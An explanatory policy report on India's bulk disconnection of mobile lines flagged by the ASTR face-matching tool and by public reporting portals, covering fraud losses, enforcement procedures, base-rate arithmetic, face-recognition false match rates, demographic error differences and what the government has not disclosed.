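# Mass automated disconnection of phone subscribers and the oversight of state enforcement algorithms

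## What is a bulk disconnection, and what does a person lose with a phone number?

Bulk disconnection means cutting off many individually selected phone lines based on a list or a rule. Governments order it mainly to fight fraud, since scammers need phone numbers and often get them with forged or borrowed identity papers. Software increasingly draws up the list. In July 2026 India's Ministry of Communications told parliament that ASTR, an AI face-matching tool, had flagged 8.8 million lines that operators disconnected after the holders failed to prove their identity again, according to Prokerala's *Govt disconnects over 88 lakh suspicious mobile connections to tackle cyber frauds* (2026). Welfare agencies likewise use software to choose which claimants' payments to stop or reclaim.

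India had 1,204 million active mobile lines that month, according to the telecom regulator's bulletin *Highlights of Telecom Subscription Data at the end of July 2026* (TRAI, 2026). The 8.8 million, which is a running total, therefore equals about 0.7% of the lines in use. The minister had already given parliament a figure of more than 8.8 million in February, according to the ministry's own account, *Union Minister Shri Jyotiraditya Scindia highlights measures undertaken through Digital Intelligence Platform* (2026). By October a junior minister was giving a figure of just over 8.2 million (Prokerala, *Govt disconnects over 82 lakh fraudulent mobile connections via ASTR*, 2026). A running total can fall only if operators restore lines or the ministry changes how it counts, and the junior minister gave no reason in the reported speech.

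### How it differs from a shutdown or an unpaid bill

In a network shutdown, the authorities order operators to switch off service across a whole area. Everyone there loses service, no one is accused of anything, and service returns for everyone at once. Disconnection for non-payment affects individual subscribers, who know the cause and can fix it by paying. Indian prepaid users routinely face this. Hindustan Times' *30-day recharges, voice-only plans* (2026) describes a member of parliament's complaint that 28-day plans force people to pay 13 times a year to keep a line running.

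In a bulk disconnection, the authority cuts off lines it suspects were registered with false papers or belong to people who hold too many. Subscribers may not know why they lost service, and paying does not restore it. They have to persuade someone or complete a procedure, which takes documents, time and a working channel of communication, and the disconnection has just removed that channel.

### The stages of enforcement

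Any system of this kind, for phone lines or for welfare, passes through seven stages:

1. Data: operators and agencies assemble the records to search. For phones, the core is the KYC ("know your customer") file, meaning the identity documents, photo and other checks that a company must collect before it activates a line.
2. Flag: software or an official marks a line or person as suspect. A flag is not yet a decision.
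3. Notice: somebody tells the subscriber, usually with an order to prove identity again by a deadline or lose the line. This is re-verification.
4. Decision: an official, an operator or a default rule settles the case. If the subscriber misses the deadline, the default rule settles it.
5. Cutoff: the operator disables the line.
6. Appeal: the subscriber asks someone with the power to reverse the decision.
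7. Restoration: the operator returns the same number, and anyone who had acted on the cutoff undoes what they did.

A wrongful cutoff is the loss of a service by someone entitled to keep it. It can come from a wrong flag or from a failed procedure, such as a notice that never arrives.

The stages do not always run in this order. Indian rules allow an individual nine mobile connections, or six in Jammu and Kashmir, Assam and the North-East. The Department of Telecommunications set out how operators must enforce this cap in a circular of 17 August 2026, *Instructions for reverification of existing mobile connections*. Operators send subscriber records and photos to a government platform the day after they activate a line. Within four days of activation, the platform groups the lines that seem to belong to one person, on what the circular calls a "best-effort basis", and lists the groups that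 exceed the limit. From 24 August operators also had to check new customers against photos of people already at the limit. Until they can do this at the point of sale, they check a day later and immediately suspend any excess line "till resolution of the issue", so the customer loses the line before any dispute is heard. The circular names the department's regional offices as the authority for disputes and sets no time limit for settling them.

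The share of flagged lines that operators cut varies considerably. In August 2024 the government told parliament that it had flagged about 8.1 million suspected lines and that operators had cut about 7.3 million of them, or 90%, according to Rediff's *Telcos Disconnect 73 Lakh Mobile Connections*. PSU Watch's *DoT directs operators to re-verify over 6 lakh mobile connections* describes a much smaller batch, in which operators cut 8,272 of 10,834 flagged lines, or 76%. It also reports an order giving the holders of 680,000 further lines 60 days to re-verify. Flagged lines that were not cut had either passed the check or were still waiting for it, and the totals do not separate the two.

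The gap between flagging and action is far wider in spam enforcement. *TRAI cracks down on spam calls* (Mehta, 2026) reported that AI had flagged 19.9 billion suspected spam communications, compared with action against about 124,000 numbers and other telecom resources. Each flag marks a single call or message, so the ratio doesn't measure error, but it shows that a regulator can flag on an enormous scale and still take comparatively little action.

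The data stage can also affect many people nobody complained about. By mid-July 2026, operators had cut 5.09 million lines on the basis of 1.118 million citizen reports of suspected fraud, according to Prokerala's July article. The department said it analyses the reports together and does not act on single reports. If each report names one number, operators cut nearly 4 million lines that nobody had reported.

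### What depends on a number

A phone number lets people reach its holder and, increasingly, identifies the holder to other organisations. Banks, payment apps and government portals text a one-time password to the registered number and treat whoever enters it as the account holder. When the number is disconnected, the codes stop arriving, and the holder can be locked out of accounts that have nothing wrong with them.

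Phone theft shows how much people depend on their phones. In August 2026, Hyderabad's police commissioner warned of gangs that combine pickpocketing with online fraud to empty victims' bank accounts, according to The Siasat Daily's *Stolen phones drain bank accounts in hybrid cyber fraud* (2026).

*The Cost of Telecom Cyber Security* (Jugiani, 2025), a paper for the consumer group CUTS International, describes how Indian services rely on phone numbers to identify people. CUTS opposes parts of 2025 rules that let the government make platforms check that an account holder's name matches the name on the SIM, and the paper argues against them, but its facts about phone use are also relevant to disconnection. The businesses that identify customers by number include banks, insurers, payment apps, food delivery, ride-hailing, education apps and shops. Some benefits are also tied to a number. Rajasthan's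 MAA health scheme, for instance, requires women to register with their own mobile numbers. The 2025 rules also let the government order operators and platforms to block a number without prior notice, if it records its reasons in writing.

A person who loses a phone number can also lose the messaging accounts registered to it. Lokmat Times reported that India's 13.6 million disconnections based on citizens' feedback were accompanied by action on nearly 2.4 million WhatsApp accounts. Accounts may become more closely tied to numbers through "SIM-binding", a requirement that a messaging app work only while the SIM it was registered with is in the phone. *Limit SIM-binding to risky accounts, groups write to Department of Telecommunications* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that CUTS and two business groups said they supported the fight against fraud but asked the telecom department to limit the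 requirement to risky accounts.

A disconnected subscriber may still have trouble with banks after getting the line back. The Ministry of Communications circulates a list of disconnected numbers, with reasons and dates, to the organisations on its data-sharing platform, including banks, payment firms and police. The platform had more than 1,200 organisations in February 2026 and more than 1,600 by October. The ministry also shares a score that grades a suspicious number's risk of financial fraud as medium, high or very high, and a bank may respond by delaying or declining a payment.

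Other losses are harder to count. Drivers and couriers log in to work through apps tied to their phone numbers, and customers use a small trader's number to reach the shop. Countries differ on whether a phone without a working SIM can reach the emergency services, and even where it can, an ambulance crew may be unable to call back. Operators eventually reissue disconnected numbers, so a stranger may receive the old holder's messages and login codes.

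### Phones and lines in someone else's name

One line often serves several people, and the person it is registered to may not be the one using it. Jugiani collects survey figures showing that about 76% of rural Indian women aged 15 and over use a mobile phone, but only 48% own one. So more than a third of the rural women who use a phone are using somebody else's. Jugiani estimates that nearly 400 million Indians, mostly women, children and older people, may rely on phones they do not own. That number adds up estimates from different surveys, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

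Some people own a phone but use a SIM registered to someone else, such as a husband, father or son. According to figures Jugiani gives, apparently from a study of migrant workers in Bihar, 73% of women had a phone but only 64% had a SIM in their own name. Among men, the shares were 91% and 83%.

The registered holder of a phone line may not be the person who uses it, which can cause problems at two stages. When lines are flagged, a man who has bought SIMs for his wife, parents and children can look like someone hoarding lines. When notices go out, the registered holder is told to re-verify, but he may be working in another state while the person using the line has no papers for it. A single cutoff can then take away both a mother's bank codes and a child's school account. The number of disconnected lines probably understates how many people lose something.

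### False positives, precision and base rates

A false positive is a genuine subscriber or claimant whom the system flags. The number of false positives depends on the quality of the test and on the base rate, which is the share of the whole population that is fraudulent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent.

In a hypothetical example, an operator has 1,000,000 lines, of which 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent. Its test catches 95% of the fraudulent lines and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones, so it flags 9,500 fraudulent lines and 9,900 genuine ones. Its precision, the share of flagged lines that are fraudulent, is 9,500 out of 19,400, or 49%, so more than half the people who get a warning have done nothing wrong.

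The operator could truthfully advertise this test as 99% accurate, because it sorts 989,600 of the million lines correctly. Nearly all of those are genuine lines that it left alone, so overall accuracy gives very little information about the people flagged.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fraudulent lines the test catches and *f* the share of genuine lines it wrongly flags, then

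precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the base rate falls to 0.1%, the same test flags 950 fraudulent lines and 9,990 genuine ones. Its precision is then about 9%, compared with 91% at a base rate of 10%. A tool that works well on lines already under suspicion can therefore do badly when officials run it on everyone.

Re-verification is supposed to clear the false positives. Suppose that in the first example every fraudulent holder fails it, and so does one genuine holder in ten, because the message went astray or the papers were in another town. Operators then cut 9,500 fraudulent lines and 990 genuine ones. The official report would show 10,490 lines disconnected after failing re-verification, with no sign that 990 were genuine. India's 8.8 million is also a count of failures to re-verify, and the number of frauds among them could be nearly all or a good deal fewer.

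### The case for enforcement

The fraud itself is real and very large. Complaints to the national reporting system give the following reported losses.

| Period | Reported losses (billion rupees) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.5 | Millennium Post |
| 2022 | 22.9 | Millennium Post |
| 2023 | 74.7 | The Week's *Citizens lost over Rs 22 845 crore to cyber criminals in 2024* (2025) |
| 2024 | 228.5 | The Week |
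| 2025 | 225.0 | ThePrint's *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025* (2026) |
| January to June 2026 | 101.8 | Outlook Money's *Cyber Fraud Complaints Continue To Rise; Maharashtra Records Highest Losses* |

ThePrint's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 5.1 million complaints, while The New Indian Express' *Over 80 per cent of India's cyber fraud losses since 2020* (2026) gives 4.3 million for the same two years. Their figures for the money lost are almost identical.

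Victims rarely get that money back. Between 2021 and May 2026 they reported losing 644 billion rupees. The authorities froze 107 billion and refunded 3.2 billion, according to Outlook Money. The refunds come to about half a rupee for every hundred lost. The Week's *How gaps in banking system and policing are fuelling cyber fraud* (2026) explains that the money moves quickly through layers of "mule" accounts, which criminals borrow or open under false identities, and that police struggle to follow it. Because recovery mostly fails, preventing fraud matters a great deal, and a phone line with forged papers is one of the few things the state can remove before anyone loses money.

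Older people have the most at stake. In 2025, 103,488 senior citizens reported losing 40 billion rupees, or about 387,000 each, and 463,114 women reported losing 37.6 billion, or about 81,000 each, according to ANI's *Cyber Fraud* (2026). These groups also often depend on a phone line in a relative's name, so both lax and careless enforcement harm them.

Defenders of bulk disconnection can fairly point out that, in the ordinary Indian procedure, a flagged subscriber only has to show their papers again, and that a criminal with forged papers will usually not turn up. However, many honest people do not turn up either, so failing to appear is weaker evidence of fraud than it seems.

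It is much harder to tell whether cutting lines has reduced losses. Losses dipped slightly in 2025, and the first half of 2026 ran about 10% below the 2025 pace, which is consistent with enforcement working. But if the 7.3 million lines cut by August 2024 belong to the same running total as today's 8.8 million, as seems likely, most of the cutting was already done in the year when losses tripled. Losses might have been worse without it. Other measures were also under way, including a block on foreign calls disguised as Indian ones. Ministers credit the fraud-risk score with averting more than 50 billion rupees of suspected losses over 15 months, but that figure covers warnings and declined payments, and there is no comparable figure for disconnections.

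## How does India's face-matching system choose which lines to cut?

ASTR (Artificial Intelligence and Facial Recognition powered Solution for Telecom SIM Subscriber Verification), the tool behind the 8.8 million cutoffs, looks for the same face on phone lines registered to different people. C-DOT, a government research centre for telecoms, develops the tool and won a United Nations prize for it in 2025, according to ITU's *AI & Facial Recognition Powered Solution for Telecom SIM Subscriber Verification*, the project's page on the UN telecoms agency's site.

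The tool exists because forged papers defeat a search by name. Someone who buys ten SIMs with ten sets of papers appears in the operators' files as ten customers with different names and addresses, but the photographs may show that they are the same person. A 2023 explainer in The Hindu describes a batch of SIMs blocked in Punjab in which 500 connections had one person's photo but different names and addresses.

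### From a photograph to a list of lines

The photographs come from the operators, who collect one with every application. In 2012 the Department of Telecommunications ordered them to share their subscriber records, including the photos. According to the workflow the department attached to its August 2026 circular, the platform that receives new records checks them on arrival and returns any with a missing or poor photo, and the operator has a day to resubmit.

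A neural network, a program that has learned from many example photographs, then turns each face into a list of numbers. The lists should be similar for two photos of the same person and far apart for photos of different people. According to the Department of Telecommunications' page *ASTR*, the tool allows for the tilt of the head, skin tone, and headgear such as turbans and burqas. The Hindu reports that it maps 68 points on the face. In common open-source software, 68 points mark the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw so that the program can straighten the face before encoding it, and they probably serve the same purpose here.

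ASTR compares each face with all the others and groups the similar ones. It treats two faces as the same person's if their similarity score is at least 97.5%. That figure is a chosen cut-off, not the tool's accuracy. Depending on the face-recognition network, it could correspond to one false match in a thousand pairs of strangers or one in a hundred million.

The department has not explained how it combines matching pairs of photos into groups. Photo A may match photo B, and B may match C, while A and C fall short of the threshold. A loose rule would put all three in one group, and among hundreds of millions of photos such chains can join strangers. A strict rule, under which every pair must match, would break up some real fraud groups.

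Within each group, the software compares the text of the KYC records. It uses approximate ("fuzzy") matching, which scores how alike two entries are, so "Mohd Salim" and "Mohammed Saleem" can count as one name. Similar names suggest that one person owns several phones, but if the same face appears with several unrelated names or birth dates, that suggests fraud, and the lines go on the list sent to operators. Operators also receive groups that have a single identity but more lines than one person is allowed.

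### What one face under several names can mean

When telecom minister Ashwini Vaishnaw launched the department's public portal in May 2023, he said ASTR had found one person with 5,200 connections and another with 6,900, Entrackr reported. Sellers create many such groups of connections. Biometric Update describes retailers who allegedly used one photo to activate many cards, sometimes hundreds, under different names. The person in the photo may be an innocent customer who came in for one SIM.

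If a seller has put the same image on hundreds of forms, the match is almost certain, and a computer could find it without face recognition. Different photos of people who look alike, on two lines, are much weaker evidence of a match. The ministry's totals don't separate these cases, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 8.8 million came from huge groups and how much from groups of two or three.

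Honest people can also have inconsistent records. ASTR compares details including the guardian's name and date of birth, according to MediaNama (2023), a digital policy news site. A woman who bought one SIM before her marriage and another afterwards may have two records with the same face but different surnames and guardians, first her father and then her husband. The department seems to expect such cases, because its 2026 workflow produces a separate list of "name change cases" for operators. The circular has no instructions on how operators should treat them.

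ASTR also cannot connect SIMs that a gang obtains from many real people, because it links lines by face and each SIM is registered with its owner's own face and papers. In June 2023 Delhi police arrested three people who had acquired 18 SIMs from a fourth, and MediaNama asked how this was possible if the tool was scanning every SIM. Eighteen SIMs registered to a few real people would not necessarily break either of ASTR's rules.

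### The nine-line limit

The cap of nine lines per person (six in some regions) dates from August 2012. In a December 2021 letter, the department asked subscribers with too many lines to give up the extras. If they did not, operators were to cut the most recently acquired lines until the total was within the cap. The cap was hard to enforce because it covers a person's lines across all operators, and operators had trouble identifying customers who were over it. They relied on new customers to declare the lines they already held.

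New customers still have to make that declaration, but the August 2026 circular also requires operators to check their faces against those of people already at the limit. Since 23 August the department has supplied a "representative image" of each person at the limit, which operators must download daily. The circular doesn't mention ASTR, but TelecomTalk's *88 Lakh SIMs Disconnected, Rs 1,400 Crore Fraud Prevented* describes it as one of the key systems on the platform that distributes the images. Operators had until 30 November 2026 to start running this check in real time, before activation, according to IANS's *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections* (2026).

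In the ordinary procedure, a wrongly matched subscriber gets an order to re-verify but keeps the line in the meantime. Under the limit check, a wrongly matched customer loses a line bought the day before or, once real-time checks begin, cannot buy one.

Cutting the newest line first can also hurt the wrong person. In September 2026 the department reported that a sales agent in Chhattisgarh had used citizens' identity documents to activate 25 connections without their knowledge, according to Odisha Diary's *Department of Telecommunications Cautions Citizens against fraudulent issuance of SIM cards* (2026). If an agent like this opened nine lines with one man's papers, and the man later took a new number without knowing about them, his own line would be the tenth. The operator would cut it unless he found the other nine and disowned them first.

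Because ASTR also checks the limit, the 8.8 million may include extra lines that somebody bought with genuine papers for a large family. The ministry gives no breakdown.

### From Mewat to the whole country

The department announced a pilot in the state of Haryana through memoranda in October 2021, March 2022 and August 2022, according to Candid.Technology's *GoI confirms use of facial recognition to verify SIM card users*. The pilot centred on Mewat, a region of just over a million people with a reputation for phone scams. The usually quoted figures for the pilot are about half a million bad SIMs out of 1.67 million, or 30%.

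The police were more cautious about the tool's role. Biometric Update's *Indian officials use facial recognition to identify thousands of fraudulent SIM cards* reported that police had blocked almost 500,000 SIMs in Mewat since January 2022 and had found "many" of them through ASTR. Police acted after 66,784 complaints from cybercrime victims in 2022 and arrested 1,065 people.

Other counts for Haryana are hard to reconcile with this one. The Tribune reported that the department had cut only 63,486 lines statewide between January 2022 and April 2023 after ASTR's checks. The police may have counted SIMs bought in other states and used in Mewat, which a count of Haryana's own subscribers would leave out. But a state-by-state breakdown from about the same time, published in Kashmir Bulletin, lists 524,287 disconnections in Haryana, so the department's own figures for the state differ by a factor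 of about eight. West Bengal had the most disconnections in that breakdown, with 1,234,111, about a third of the national total.

The first national run focused on lines registered with paper forms, which the government processed on its Param Siddhi supercomputer. By May 2023 the run had covered 878.5 million lines and flagged 4.087 million, or 0.47%, according to Analytics Drift's *AI Finds 40.87 Lakh Mobile Numbers Out of 87 Crore*. Operators had cut 3.661 million of the flagged lines, and the remaining cases were still in progress.

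The flagging rate in Mewat was more than 60 times the national rate, so the pilot there was a poor test of the national rollout. Almost any tool will look precise where nearly a third of the lines are bad. Paper forms may have made matching faces nationally harder still, since a scan of a small printed photograph is often a poor image of a face.

Officials have occasionally published new totals since then, including one for mid-2025 in Kashmir Life's *13.6 Million Mobile Numbers Disconnected in Telecom Fraud Crackdown*.

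| Date | Lines analysed (million) | Flagged (million) | Cut (million) | Share of flagged lines cut | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 878.5 | 4.09 | 3.66 | 90% | Entrackr |
| August 2023 | about 1,140 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 79% | MediaNama |
| December 2023 | not given | 6.7 | 5.5 | 82% | MediaNama |
| Undated, probably early 2024 | 1,340 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 88% | Department of Telecommunications |
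| August 2024 | not given | 8.1 | 7.3 | 90% | Rediff |
| By 2025 | 1,340 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 95% | ITU |
| July 2025 | not given | not given | 8.2 | | Kashmir Life |
| July 2026 | not given | not given | 8.8 | | Prokerala |
| October 2026 | not given | not given | 8.2 | | Prokerala |

The last two totals differ, probably because the junior minister's October 2026 speech reused the ministry's July 2025 figure of 8.2 million. The speech also quoted fraud losses for 2024, although figures for 2025 were available. This explanation seems more likely than operators having restored 600,000 lines, but the ministry has not confirmed it. The 8.8 million figure may also be out of date, since the minister had already given it to parliament in February.

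Some of the other published figures don't fit the series. An internal letter from May 2023 gave 3.8 million disconnections, while the press release gave 3.661 million. Outlook Business' *Government Removes 64 Lakh False Mobile Connections* repeated a 2023 report that 6.4 million connections were cancelled in six months, more than the running total at the end of that year.

The share of flagged lines that operators cut rose to 95% as pending cases closed, so at most 5% had passed re-verification by 2025. Either ASTR's flags are nearly always right, or genuine holders of flagged lines rarely complete the check.

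Oddly, the number of lines flagged grew from 6.7 million to 8.1 million while the number analysed stayed at 1,340 million. C-DOT may have searched the same records again with different rules or a different network, or may have repeated an old figure. If it changed the rules, some lines that passed one search failed the next even though their subscribers had done nothing in between.

### Disconnections that begin with the public

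Operators also cut lines after the public reports them. Chakshu, a service on the Department of Telecommunications' Sanchar Saathi portal, takes reports of suspected fraud by call, text or WhatsApp. Citizens choose a category, describe what happened, and confirm their own number with a one-time code. They may also attach a screenshot. The department writes on the portal that it verifies the event before it acts. It may then order re-verification, disconnect the line or go to the police, and it may re-verify people who file false reports.

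By mid-July 2026 the 1.118 million Chakshu reports had led to 5.09 million cut lines, or about 4.6 lines per report. The extra lines presumably come from the department's analysis, which might connect a reported number to others through a shared face, handset or seller. The department has not published its method, and this omission matters more each month because Chakshu is growing while ASTR's total has barely moved. A February 2026 answer to parliament, reported in Lokmat Times, gave 3.943 million disconnections, apparently for Chakshu. That would mean more than a million new ones in just over five months. By about September the portal's counter showed 1.23 million reports and 5.917 million actions, though an "action" may be less than disconnection.

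The regulator's rules treat ordinary spam much more gently. They call for a warning after an unregistered sender's first violation and a six-month cap on use after the second, and operators disconnect the sender only after a third. A number that turns up in the Chakshu analysis does not go through these steps.

The other public service lists the connections in a person's name. A subscriber logs in with a one-time code and can mark any number as "This is not my number" or "Not required". Either choice sends the line to its operator for re-verification, and the operator cuts it if nobody proves they are the rightful holder. By the same September count, the department had received 41.04 million requests through this service and resolved 38.99 million.

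The service had led to 13.6 million disconnections by July 2025. News On AIR's *Over 1.36 Crore Fake Mobile Connections Disconnected Under Sanchar Saathi* (2025) called them all fake, which cannot be right if they include lines that people marked as "Not required", such as genuine second numbers they no longer wanted. If the counts don't overlap, the two public services and ASTR led to about 27 million disconnections in total, with less than a third coming from ASTR.

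The public service that shows people the lines registered to them is the most useful protection an honest subscriber has, since it can reveal lines that a dishonest seller has opened. It has two weaknesses. First, a man can mark as "Not required" a line that is registered to him but that his wife uses every day. She cannot re-verify as him, and she needs his consent to transfer the line into her name. Second, the diagram attached to the August 2026 circular shows only "clean groups" of lines going to the public service. Groups that exceed the limit or contain a change of name go to the operators and officials. If the diagram is accurate, people whose lines are in those groups may not be able to see all the lines the system has attributed to them.

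### What the department has not published

The public learned about ASTR from a telecom company employee, who mentioned it at a MediaNama conference in November 2022. The ministry confirmed its use in February 2023, more than a year after the first memorandum on the pilot. The Hindu reported that there had been no public notice that customers' photographs would be used this way.

MediaNama twice asked for documents under the Right to Information Act, India's freedom-of-information law. In 2022 it requested the tender and details of where the department stored the data, how long it kept them and whether subscribers had consented. The department did not answer these questions, and an appeal failed. In 2023 MediaNama asked for the final contract, but the department refused, saying that work on ASTR contained confidential information, including subscribers' personal details. It cited section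 8(1)(a), which covers national security and similar interests, and section 8(1)(j), which covers personal information.

The privacy ground is weak. A contract with a developer need not contain subscribers' details, and the Act lets officials release a document with the exempt parts removed. The security ground is stronger, because a fraudster who knew the network and its threshold could alter photographs until they fell just short of a match. But that risk does not justify withholding the tool's error rate or how long the department keeps the photographs, since neither fact would help anyone evade the tool.

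The department's page about ASTR claims "High Precision and High recall" (recall is the share of fraudulent lines that the tool finds) but gives no figure for either. It also omits the false match rate, which is how often photos of two different people score above the threshold, the number of people who passed re-verification, and the number of lines restored after a mistake. It gives no separate results for women and men, which matter because studies of face recognition in India have found different error rates for the two, according to The Hindu. The claim about turbans and burqas would be easy to test, and C-DOT may well have tested it, but it has published no results.

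The photographs are now used for more than checking SIMs. The department lists searches for criminals and missing people among ASTR's uses, and says the tool helped identify around 165 bodies after the Balasore train crash of June 2023. A customer who gave a photograph to get a phone line is now in effect in a database that police can search.

A news search found no documented case of ASTR wrongly cutting off a genuine subscriber. The search did not cover court or consumer-forum records, where such a case would be more likely to appear, and its result is not evidence that ASTR has made no wrongful cutoffs. A person who loses a line after missing a deadline may never learn that a face match triggered the process, and many would just buy a new SIM. The closest press coverage is a March 2023 MediaNama article, which warned that face checks could make it harder for people to replace a lost SIM.

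## How many genuine subscribers can a nationwide face search flag by mistake?

The department publishes no error rate for ASTR, so outsiders have to estimate how many genuine subscribers it flags by mistake, using the arithmetic of searching a very large database and public tests of other face-recognition programs.

### Why 97.5% is not an error rate

ASTR's 97.5% threshold is a cutoff on a similarity score, not a probability, so it doesn't mean a 2.5% chance of error. Each developer chooses its own scale. Some programs score pairs of photos from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) by NIST, the US standards institute, which runs large public tests of face recognition.

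*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, describes how two programs scored a pair of John Lennon photos taken about five years apart. A 2025 program from Paravision gave the pair 0.41, a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. A 2014 program from NEC gave it 0.56, but this higher score is much weaker evidence that the photos show the same person, because about one in 500 pairs of strangers would reach it with that program. The older program failed to match him.

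The false match rate is useful for estimating this number. Testers measure it by running the program on many pairs of photos of different people and calculating the share that score at or above the match threshold. A stricter threshold lowers the rate, but the program then misses more pairs that show the same person.

### One face against one, and everyone against everyone

Grother notes that Apple puts the false match rate of Face ID, its phone lock, at about one in a million. The phone compares a face with only one stored face, so a stranger has about one chance in a million of unlocking it.

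ASTR compares each face with all the others. Let *N* be the number of other people's photos in the database and *f* the false match rate. Each comparison adds *f* to the number of false matches to expect, so

expected false matches per person = *N* × *f*.

ASTR's first national run covered 878.5 million lines. With Face ID's false match rate, each subscriber would match about 880 strangers on average.

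If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a person falsely matches at least one stranger in *N* comparisons is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, since (1 − *f*)^*N* is the chance of matching none. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula, and its result is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. The table applies the formula to the first national run and to a search the size of the Mewat pilot.

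| False match rate | False matches per line, national run | Lines with at least one, national run (878.5 million lines) | Lines with at least one, pilot-sized run (1.67 million lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 880 | practically all | 1.4 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.88 | 514 million (58%) | 2,800 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00088 | 770,000 (0.09%) | 3 |

A search of 878.5 million photos compares about 386 quadrillion pairs. Even if only one pair in a trillion were falsely matched, the search would produce 386,000 false pairs and flag some 770,000 lines, two for each pair.

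The Mewat pilot was a poor test of the national rollout because Mewat has a high rate of fraud and because the pilot was small. At a false match rate of one in a billion comparisons, a search of 1.67 million lines would wrongly match about 2,800, which would be hard to notice among the half a million bad SIMs usually quoted for Mewat. The same program, run nationwide at that threshold, would match more than half the country's lines to a stranger.

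The number of false pairs also grows with the square of the database's size. ASTR had analysed 1.34 billion lines by about early 2024, roughly 50% more than in its first run. At a false match rate of one in a trillion, the number of lines in false pairs would rise from 770,000 to about 1.8 million.

These figures assume that every line belongs to a different person, though many Indians hold two SIMs, and that false matches are spread evenly. False matches are concentrated among people with a twin or a common type of face, so fewer lines would be flagged, some of them repeatedly. The formula also assumes that the program compares each face with every other one and that the false match rate stays the same as the database grows. NIST reports that most search programs work this way but that a significant minority do not, and that some of those keep the number of false alarms steady whatever the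 size of the database. C-DOT has not disclosed which kind ASTR uses.

### Who gets mistaken for whom

Face search has become very good at finding a person who is in the database. Grother put his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other faces, and programs from about 2023 ranked it first when he searched with later photos, including one in sunglasses and one with his head turned 60 degrees. But he said this success depends on certain conditions, including that the database contains another photo of the person. Most honest subscribers have no second identity for ASTR to find, so any match under another name is a mistake. Grother's database was also only about a seventieth the size of ASTR's first run.

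Twins and siblings are the hardest cases. In NIST's test on 12 million police photos, high scores between photos labeled as different people came partly from twins and siblings and partly from records that listed one person under two identities. Grother puts identical twins at about 0.7% of people in the United States and 0.3% in East Asia, but gives no figure for India. If the East Asian share held in India, about 2.6 million of the 878.5 million lines would belong to an identical twin. Not all of these subscribers have a living twin with a separate line, but the number is of the same order as the 4.087 million lines that ASTR flagged in that run.

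Poor photographs cause both missed matches and false ones. In an example from Grother, an image of 32 by 24 pixels received a high score against a photo of someone else. NIST is more cautious about the general pattern. Its tests found that bad photos make programs miss more true matches, but their effect on false matches depends on the program and still needs study.

Ageing mostly causes missed matches. A 2024 program from Clearview AI failed to find 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys photographed in their early teens when testers searched for them ten years later. A miss lets a fraudster go undetected but doesn't directly harm honest subscribers. If officials loosen the threshold to match old photos, however, false matches rise for everyone, which puts honest subscribers at risk.

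False match rates vary with sex, age and region of birth, even when the photos are good. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches happen mainly because faces look alike, and that a program can be worse at telling members of a group apart if it was trained on too few images of that group. NIST generally finds more false matches among women, the old and the very young, and among Asian and African faces, though there are exceptions and some programs show little difference.

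False alarm rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. In a NIST test that searched about 728,000 border photos, one program raised false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for East European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave the program more chances to err, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

The most relevant result for India comes from Grother, who used one program at one fixed threshold on men aged 20 to 35. Pairs of Indian-born men falsely matched about once in 3,700 comparisons, against about once in 24,000 for Polish-born men. A national search would need a stricter threshold, so the ratio of more than six to one is more useful than the rates themselves. Other programs may do better or worse.

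ASTR may well suffer less from this, because C-DOT built it for Indian subscribers. If C-DOT trained the network mainly on Indian faces, the gap between Indians and Europeans would not matter much. Error rates could still differ between women and men, or between old and young. A single threshold for everyone would then produce most of the errors in the groups whose faces the network is worst at telling apart.

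NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with false match rates of one in 100,000 for women and one in 10 million for men, and no false matches between the sexes. A thousand searches for women who are not in the database produce about 200 false alarms, while a thousand such searches for men produce about 8. Indian women are less likely than men to have a phone line in their own name, but being a minority in the records would give them little protection from false matches.

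Published evidence on Indian systems is thin. *Voter ID Data Was Used To Build Telangana's Facial Recognition System* (Rizwan, 2025) describes state government documents about a different tool, which checks a live photo against a stored one for pensions and other services. In successful cases, photos of the same person scored above 90%, but in some failures they scored only 34 to 50%. These are selected examples of missed matches and don't include a false match rate.

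### Why different names do not clear a lookalike

ASTR's comparison of names protects an honest person who has several SIMs, but it gives almost no protection to two strangers who look alike.

If photos of a schoolteacher in Kerala and a mechanic in Assam scored above the match threshold, ASTR would treat their different names, birth dates and addresses as a sign of forged papers, even though the details differ because they are two people.

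A fraudster with two sets of forged papers nearly always has two names, and so do two strangers mistaken for one person. A difference in names therefore does not make fraud more or less likely, and nearly all the 770,000 lines in the one-in-a-trillion case would remain under suspicion after the names were compared.

The software may also treat lookalikes with similar names as one person and add their lines together, which could put the total over the nine-line limit.

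### Evidence that would separate them

The details that would help are those that strangers rarely share. Each would also let some real fraud through.

Flagging lines under different names only when both the face and the full birth date match would spare most lookalikes. A 50-year span contains about 18,000 dates, so two adult strangers seldom share one. Lines that match on both probably belong to one person or to twins. Twins would need a separate check, such as whether the two names appear together in older family records. The rule would miss forgers who also change the birth date.

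Comparing faces only among customers of the same shop would greatly reduce false matches. Suppose a shop has sold 5,000 SIMs and the false match rate is one in a billion. A customer would match 0.88 strangers on average across the country, but only 0.000005 among the shop's other customers. If two lines from that shop have the same face under different names, coincidence is a very unlikely explanation. C-DOT evidently has the data, since 71,000 sales points have been blacklisted so far, according to its entry on the ITU site. Flagging only matches within a shop would miss gangs that spread their purchases across many shops.

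Comparing faces only within a district cuts the number of false matches in proportion to the smaller database. But twins and siblings often live near each other, so they can still be mistaken for one another, and the search would miss gangs' use of SIMs bought in other states.

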